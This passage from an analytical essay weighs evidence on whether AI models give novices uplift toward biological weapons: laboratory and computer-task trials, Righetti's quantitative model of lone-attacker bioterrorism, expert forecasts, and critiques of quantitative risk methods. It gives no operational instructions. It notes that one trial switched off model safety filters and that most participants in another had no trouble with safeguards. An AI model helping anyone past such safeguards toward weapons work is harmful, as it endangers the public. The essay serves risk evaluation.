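| Amazon, 2026 | 527 | Attack plans for four kinds of weapon | An unreleased model | Material uplift for radiological weapons only |
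| Scale AI and SecureBio | 57 | Biology tasks on a computer | Several from 2025 | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% |
| Los Alamos | 10 | Three-day laboratory procedure | ChatGPT o1 | 4 of 5 finished, against 3 of 5 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Eight weeks of laboratory work | Several from 2025 | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% |

Results differed most between the computer tasks, where AI help more than tripled accuracy, and Active Site's core tasks, where it produced no measurable gain. Participants in both studies used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models cannot explain the difference, which must come mostly from the tasks and the people.

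A written question usually contains the information needed to answer it, but a novice in a laboratory has to notice what matters and describe it to the model. Someone whose cells are dying may not think to mention how they handled the flask. A photograph might help, but 40% of Active Site's AI group never uploaded one. A single mistake can also ruin a laboratory task even if every other step is done correctly, whereas a test gives credit for each question separately.

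The participants also differed. Some of Scale's recruits had experience testing language models or writing prompts, while Active Site gave its participants four hours of training. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-term Resilience, a British think tank, told Hindustan Times that people with advanced degrees in biology might gain more from AI than those with no scientific background. Chan and colleagues also expect gains to vary with training, but call the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed. Active Site found no sign that people with more biology experience gained more at cell culture, but it could not test Nelson's suggestion because it recruited only novices.

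A time limit can hide a gain from AI or produce one that would disappear with more time. With 156 hours, some participants may have run out of time while still making progress. A longer trial might have turned the AI group's lead at the intermediate steps into extra successes, or it might equally have let the internet group catch up.

Safeguards also changed what the trials measured. Active Site switched off the filters on its models, so its result shows what a novice could get from an unprotected model. This is the right comparison for deciding whether a model needs safeguards, but it overstates the help a novice would get from a model whose filters block dangerous requests. Scale's participants used models with safeguards, and 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. But they were answering test questions, and someone who openly asked for help building a weapon might have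 met more resistance.

A model's age matters more when comparing trials from different years. A null result for GPT-4 is little evidence about models released three years later, and even Active Site's result was dated by the time it appeared. Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote for METR that developers launched four new leading models while it was running. He suggests running large trials about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies use for each release. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, which he considers comparable to the cost of a good set of test questions. He thinks the shortage of people able to organise such trials is a greater obstacle than the cost.

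Active Site planned to publish a follow-up later in 2026. Torres told Hindustan Times in May that newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong DNA sequences. According to the same article, models would probably have improved again by the time the results came out.

The first trial should make a second easier to interpret because it gives an estimate, though an imprecise one, of how many novices can complete such tasks without AI. Experts had disagreed about this. If 20% of the AI group completed the same tasks in a later trial, it would now be hard to explain the result by saying that many novices would have succeeded without AI.

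### What volunteers and harmless tasks leave out

The volunteers did not intend to hurt anyone, and Active Site paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, and did not let them study the tasks at home. A committed attacker might work for years, learn to use the models better and keep going after failures that would discourage a student. Righetti thinks trials may underestimate what AI can do in the real world, both for these reasons and because people can take months to build useful tools on top of a new model.

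But the organisers also supplied much that an attacker would lack, including a well-equipped laboratory and ready materials, and the participants had no reason to hide. They did the core tasks separately, so even the nine people who succeeded at all three did not take a virus from a genetic sequence to a finished product on their own. Hong and colleagues caution that the results do not show that these people could set up a laboratory or carry out a complete project. Secrecy could reduce the benefit of AI to an attacker by making experiments harder, or increase it by preventing the attacker from asking a specialist. Trials with volunteers in an open laboratory cannot settle which effect is larger.

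According to Hindustan Times, making the components of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. A team at Microsoft designed 76,000 altered DNA sequences on a computer to test whether companies that sell DNA would notice them. The team never made the sequences to see if they worked, having been warned that others might interpret this as developing weapons. Published trials therefore use harmless organisms, and none has tested whether AI could help someone sustain production long enough to make a weapon on a large scale.

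Even with a perfect stand-in, a small trial could miss an increase in risk because success is so rare. If none of 75 people completed a task, the true success rate could still be about 4%. In the earlier example of would-be attackers, the tool raised the success rate from 0.12% to 0.40%. A trial would need about 5,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. At Active Site's average of roughly $12,400 per participant, the trial would cost about $129 million. The real figure would be lower, since Righetti says most of the costs are fixed, but the organisers would still have to find more than 10,000 people and enough laboratory space.

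## From added capability to expected deaths

A trial can show how much a tool raises people's chance of success, but an estimate of expected deaths also needs the number of people, how often they would try and how many a success would kill. Let *N* be the number of people of one type, *r* their attempt rate, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the average number of deaths from a success. A subscript 1 means with the tool, and 0 means without it. The deaths the tool adds each year are then

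the sum, over all types of actor, of *N* × (*r*₁*p*₁*h*₁ − *r*₀*p*₀*h*₀).

If the tool changes only the chance of success, each term becomes *N* × *r* × *h* × (*p*₁ − *p*₀). Suppose that in a group of a million people, one in a million tries each year, each success kills 10,000 people, and a tool raises the success rate from 1% to 11%. The tool adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. If only one person in ten million tries, the same uplift adds 100. A tool that lets already capable actors attack more often or kill more people per attack changes *r* or *h* instead.

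### A model of the lone attacker

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) puts numbers into this formula for one kind of attack, in which an individual or very small group makes a virus to start an epidemic. It leaves out states, larger groups, chemical weapons and diseases such as anthrax, so its totals cover only part of the danger.

He divides potential attackers into people with doctorates in laboratory biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics ("science graduates" below), and everyone else who could afford to try. He also splits the chance of success into three stages. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for his baseline and the second is for his main AI scenario.

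| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.1%, then 1% |
| Would also overcome the obstacles outside it | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million people | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |
| Chance that a release starts an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
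| Deaths in an epidemic | 2.5 million | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |

The evidence is best for the first and last rows. Righetti estimated the numbers of people by scaling US degree statistics up to the world. He based the deaths on records of natural epidemics going back to 1600, and gives a 90% range of 100,000 to 10 million. The average depends heavily on the worst cases. Most of the sources he compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths, but leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers this to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

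Experts disagree much more about laboratory success. Some of those Righetti interviewed thought that even a biologist with a PhD would struggle outside their own speciality, while others thought most novices could manage with online resources. Survey answers implied that PhDs had about an 11% chance of success, but an earlier panel of 12 experts had estimated 55% to 75% for highly skilled people. Righetti settled on 20%, with a range of 5% to 50%.

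The third row covers obstacles such as DNA order screening and police detection. Nobody has direct data on these, so Righetti looked at other difficult crimes, including terrorist plots, attempts to assassinate US presidents, and 23 sophisticated heists, of which only five failed. He then raised the figure for people with less training, because any of them who had succeeded in the laboratory would probably be unusually capable.

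In the fifth row, an epidemic means at least 10,000 deaths. Righetti's 20% estimate relies heavily on private conversations with experts, and he withholds some of the details because they are sensitive. Outsiders therefore cannot fully check the estimate, and every result changes in proportion to it.

The AI scenario starts from two hypothetical test results. In a randomised trial, AI raises the share of science graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza from 1% to 11%. In a second trial, AI helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges rates as satisfactory. Righetti infers the other changes in the table from these results. He leaves the third row unchanged because he expects two effects to cancel out: AI would help with planning, but the people who succeed in the laboratory would no longer be unusually capable.

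His results, with 90% ranges in brackets, are as follows.

| | Baseline | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out such an attack | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Reviewers' median for the chance | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
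| Reviewers' median for deaths | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, before any new safeguards. This figure is an average. In almost every year nobody would die in such an attack, but in a very bad year millions might.

The number of able people rises 11-fold but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because Righetti assumes that most of the people who gain the ability are less likely to try than PhDs are. The sevenfold rise is less uncertain than the wide ranges suggest, because the last two rows of the first table are the same in both worlds. An error in either row would change both totals by the same factor, so it would affect the number of added deaths but not the ratio.

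Righetti's death figures are medians, but the formula requires the mean, which is higher because a few of his simulations contain enormous epidemics. Multiplying his central estimates directly gives about 4,000 deaths a year in the baseline and 28,000 in the AI scenario, roughly double his published figures.

The reviewers were six subject experts and five "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. Righetti advised them to spend about five hours on their estimates. They had read his draft first, so their broad agreement with him is weaker support than 11 independent estimates would be. Some of their individual ranges did not overlap. The experts' median for expected deaths rose from 5,000 to 7,000, while their median for the chance of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%. This can happen because each median comes from a separate question, so the difference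 between two medians is weak evidence. The web summary of GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives 0.1% and 0.6% as Righetti's own conclusion, but these match the reviewers' medians rather than his figures in the full paper.

In a further scenario, AI or another technology also helps discover new viruses. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only a little more, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rise to 52,000, mainly because Righetti assumes the average epidemic would kill 10 million people.

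### Which people add the risk

Biology PhDs account for much of the baseline risk but little of the increase. The next table gives the expected number of attempts each year by people who could make the virus, before accounting for obstacles outside the laboratory. The figures were calculated from Righetti's central estimates, and he did not publish them himself.

| | Baseline | AI scenario | Increase |
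|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| Science graduates | 0.006 | 0.132 | 0.126 |
| Others | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| Total | 0.017 | 0.190 | 0.173 |

PhDs make about half of the baseline attempts but account for only 5% of the increase. AI doubles their success rate, raising it by 20 percentage points, which is twice the gain for science graduates. But there are 133 science graduates for every PhD, so their smaller gain adds 14 times as many attempts.

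Obstacles outside the laboratory change these shares, but Righetti's paper describes them inconsistently. His summary tables label the row for these obstacles as the share of people who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped", which would mean that PhDs are stopped more often than anyone else. The body of the paper gives nearly the same figures as success rates, and only that reading fits his results. It gives a yearly chance of an epidemic of 0.16% in the baseline and 1.14% in the AI scenario, close to his 0.15% and 1.05%, while the literal reading of the tables gives about 2.7% in the AI scenario. If the figures are success rates, PhDs account for 74% of the baseline risk and 12% of the increase.

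This pattern depends on an uncertain estimate of how much more likely PhDs are to try. Righetti's central estimate is that they are ten times as likely as graduates in the baseline, but his range for PhDs goes up to 3 per million. At that rate, and with the other groups unchanged, PhDs would account for about 59% of the increase, which would reverse the conclusion about which group a safeguard most needs to stop.

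### Smaller uplift, or no extra attempts

The next table recalculates the yearly chance of an epidemic from the same central estimates under different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Yearly chance | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.16% | |
| Full AI scenario | 1.14% | 0.97 points |
| Attempt rates do not rise | 0.69% | 0.53 points |
| Attempt rates do not rise, and only science graduates gain ability | 0.47% | 0.31 points |
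| All gains in ability are a tenth as large | 0.30% | 0.13 points |
| Gains are a tenth as large, and attempt rates do not rise | 0.21% | 0.05 points |
| Attempt rates rise, but nobody gains ability | 0.20% | 0.04 points |

The hypothetical trial result alone accounts for less than a third of the added risk. The rest depends on Righetti's inferences about PhDs, people without science degrees, and attempt rates. The added risk would be about 18 times smaller if graduates gained 1 point instead of 10, the other groups' gains shrank in proportion, and nobody became more willing to try. His estimate of 12,000 added deaths a year would then fall to about 650.

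A gain of 10 points is a large assumption, since it exceeds any gain that Active Site's trial of mid-2025 models is likely to have missed. That trial's tasks also stopped short of a complete project. Newer models may do better, but Righetti's scenario describes a possible future result, and nobody has yet measured such a gain.

A trial's success rate also doesn't translate directly to real attackers. The participants in Righetti's hypothetical trial have three months, $100,000 and a financial reward for success. He estimates that only 32% of attackers who put in one month would continue for three, and only 8% for a year. If everyone who gave up before three months failed, about a third of those who continued would have to succeed for the whole group to reach 11%. Righetti applies the trial's 11% to all attackers, so he may overstate the effect of the uplift. On the other hand, he doesn't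 account for the possibility that AI could keep some attackers from giving up.

The trial would split 100 participants into two groups of 50. The control group could use AI models from about 2023, so any help from those models counts as part of the baseline. With groups this small, researchers would find a statistically significant difference only about a third of the time, even if AI really raised the success rate from 1% to 11%. Righetti sensibly also requires that another team replicate the result.

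His own tests show how strongly the inputs interact. Raising only the graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only their attempt rate to one per million leaves expected deaths below 33,000. Raising both rates takes expected deaths above 100,000.

### How many of the newly able would try

Trials can narrow down the laboratory success rate, but they can't measure how many people would try to start an epidemic. Righetti counts someone as trying if they put in at least a month of effort. He thinks further research is less likely to reduce the uncertainty in this number than in the other quantities, although governments may have private information.

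Righetti compared several kinds of evidence. Past cases of people who pursued biological agents, and who might have chosen an epidemic if they could, suggest about 0.01 attempts a year per million science graduates. There have been about 32 publicly listed plots against US presidents in 400 million person-years, or roughly 0.1 per million. Some experts and forecasters in a survey gave rates as high as 100 per million, which is 10,000 times the lowest figure. Righetti found these rates unreasonable and suspected that the respondents had misread the question.

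Public records also miss attempts that fail early or that the police keep quiet. For ricin, a plant poison, Righetti counts about eight publicly known incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some specialists told him that more than 10 people a year actually intend to use it.

His rates create the reverse problem when applied to everyone in the model, including people who would fail. They imply about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide, far more than the few publicly known cases of terrorists pursuing biological weapons for mass murder. Either nearly all attempts go unnoticed, or people who could not succeed are much less likely to try. If the second explanation is right, people may become more likely to try once AI makes them able to succeed.

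For one group, the added successes each year are

*N* × [*r*₀(*p*₁ − *p*₀) + (*r*₁ − *r*₀)*p*₁].

The first part is the effect of greater ability on people who would have tried anyway. The second is the effect of more people trying, at the new, higher success rate. Among science graduates in Righetti's scenario, the first part adds 0.060 attempts a year by able people, and the second, a doubling of the attempt rate, adds 0.066. If the success rate had stayed at 1%, that doubling would have added only 0.006.

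Righetti doubled the rate for graduates and others because people might be more willing to try if they knew that AI made success much more likely. Someone who expects a year's work and a 1% chance of success has less reason to start than someone who expects three months' work and a 20% chance. But three reviewers declined to raise the rate, and one called doing so "too speculative". Some evidence supports their caution. The Covid-19 pandemic showed the world what a virus can do, yet it does not seem to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons. Lone attackers may differ, since they have fewer allies to protect from an epidemic.

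People decide whether to attempt an attack based on how capable they think they are, which can be very different from how capable they are. The novices in the computer-based trial, for example, were overconfident. A chatbot that raised people's confidence without improving their skills would lead to more attempts but few extra successes. It could even save lives if it led a would-be bomber to spend months on a virus that never worked. AI could also make people more capable without their realising it, in which case the attempt rate would stay the same.

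Confidence in AI may also fall with experience, as it did among Active Site's participants, but by then an attacker would already have made an attempt. Researchers could at least ask volunteers at different stages how likely they think they are to succeed. That would measure AI's effect on perceived ability, but not the effect of perceived ability on whether someone attacks.

### Other forecasts

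In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reported on a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters. Respondents estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how AI would change that chance. Righetti drew on the same survey for some of his model's inputs, so its results are not fully independent of his model.

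| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The survey's baseline is twice Righetti's even though its threshold for deaths is ten times as high. This is partly because the survey covers every epidemic that people cause, including those from laboratory accidents. Both sources put the risk with advanced AI at several times the baseline, but their agreement depends on how many people Righetti assumes would gain the ability to make the virus. If half of all science graduates did, and everything else in his scenario stayed the same, his model would give a chance of about 3.6%, almost three times the experts' 1.25%.

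Oddly, the median expert also expected more risk from a high test score than from AI that enables half of all non-experts. The respondents may have taken the test score as a sign of much wider progress, or the gap may just reflect their uncertainty. Either way, they do not seem to have multiplied a chain of probabilities as Righetti does.

Most of the survey's respondents did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Given that result, a literal reading of the survey gives a risk of 1.5% for 2028. But Active Site's participants also had o3 and showed no measurable gain on the core tasks, which is a reason not to assume from the test score that AI had already enabled large numbers of novices.

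The median expert in the survey thought that protecting AI models from misuse and screening DNA orders would together remove about nine tenths of the added risk. This is an opinion, and nobody had tested these measures against real attackers, but the estimate suggests that the experts thought others besides AI developers could counter uplift.

In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (August 2026), Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang use a shorter version of the formula, attempt rate × success rate × severity, and rate each factor separately in words. They ask whether civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts that are not between great powers make catastrophic terrorism more dangerous as AI improves.

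| How the danger might grow | Attempts | Success | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters pass on skills from war zones | Unlikely to rise | Likely to rise | Might rise |
| AI helps to plan attacks | Likely to rise | Likely to rise | Might rise |
| AI helps groups to coordinate | Might rise | Might rise | Might rise |

They are least confident in the last row, because there is no precedent for AI helping groups coordinate in ways they could not before. Their example for the first row is Mexican cartels, whose drone attacks rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. They argue that war zones teach practical skills that openly available AI does not, but most of the growth in attacks came before the reports that cartel members had trained in Ukraine.

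Kempkey and colleagues stress that the ratings give the direction of a change, not its size. Expected harm would rise by a third if attempts, success and severity each rose by 10%, and 27-fold if each tripled, yet both cases could receive the same three ratings. Kempkey and colleagues also count a larger pool of capable people as part of the attempt rate, whereas Righetti counts it under laboratory success, so the two attempt rates are not directly comparable. They think AI-assisted planning is likely to increase attempts, which supports the direction of Righetti's change but does not show whether the rate would double.

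### Whether to put numbers on terrorism at all

Engineers developed quantitative risk assessment for systems such as power plants, where they can test parts and count failures. Terrorists choose their targets and methods and may change both when defences improve, so past frequencies are a poor guide, and some specialists doubt that such methods suit terrorism. Righetti acknowledges that analysts using similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached vastly different conclusions.

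Experience will not settle the question soon either, because a decade without an epidemic is likely under both estimates. The chance of such a decade is 98.5% if the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.15%, and 90% if it is 1.05%.

Multiplying many uncertain numbers increases the uncertainty. The reviewers' ranges spanned about a factor of 10 for the number of capable people, 100 for the chance of an epidemic and 1,000 for expected deaths. Righetti warned them that people who break an event into many steps tend to underestimate its probability, because they treat the steps as unrelated. One reviewer replied that laboratory and operational success were too intertwined to separate, and another said, "I lose track of what I think as I work through".

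The main reply is that a decision about safeguards already implies a judgment about how large the added risk is. A company that releases a model without safeguards is treating that risk as small enough to accept, even if it never writes down a figure. Writing the figures down lets critics see which ones matter. For example, readers who reject Righetti's doubling of attempt rates can remove it and find that about half of the added risk remains, which they couldn't do with a verdict of "significant risk".

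This defence works better for comparisons than for totals. Righetti's model helps show that uplift and attempt rates reinforce each other, or how much one assumption contributes to the result. It gives much less reason to prefer 14,000 deaths a year to 1,400 or 140,000, which are both within his range. He recommends using such estimates alongside qualitative evidence, and many specialists prefer "semi-quantitative" assessments for the same reason.

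*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes a way to keep the estimates tied to evidence as AI improves. It pairs each quantity in a risk model with a test of AI ability. Experts estimate how the quantity would change if an AI could solve tasks up to a given difficulty, and state how confident they are. Researchers can then use new test results to update the risk estimate without another full survey of the experts. The experts still have to guess how a test score relates to real attacks, so the method makes their judgments easier to update but not necessarily more accurate.

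To save effort, analysts using the method can leave some quantities unlinked to AI ability, such as the frequency of attempts when factors other than AI keep it within narrow limits. This would be risky for biological attacks, because nobody knows whether the attempt rate is that constrained, and its assumed rise accounts for nearly half of the added risk in Righetti's scenario.
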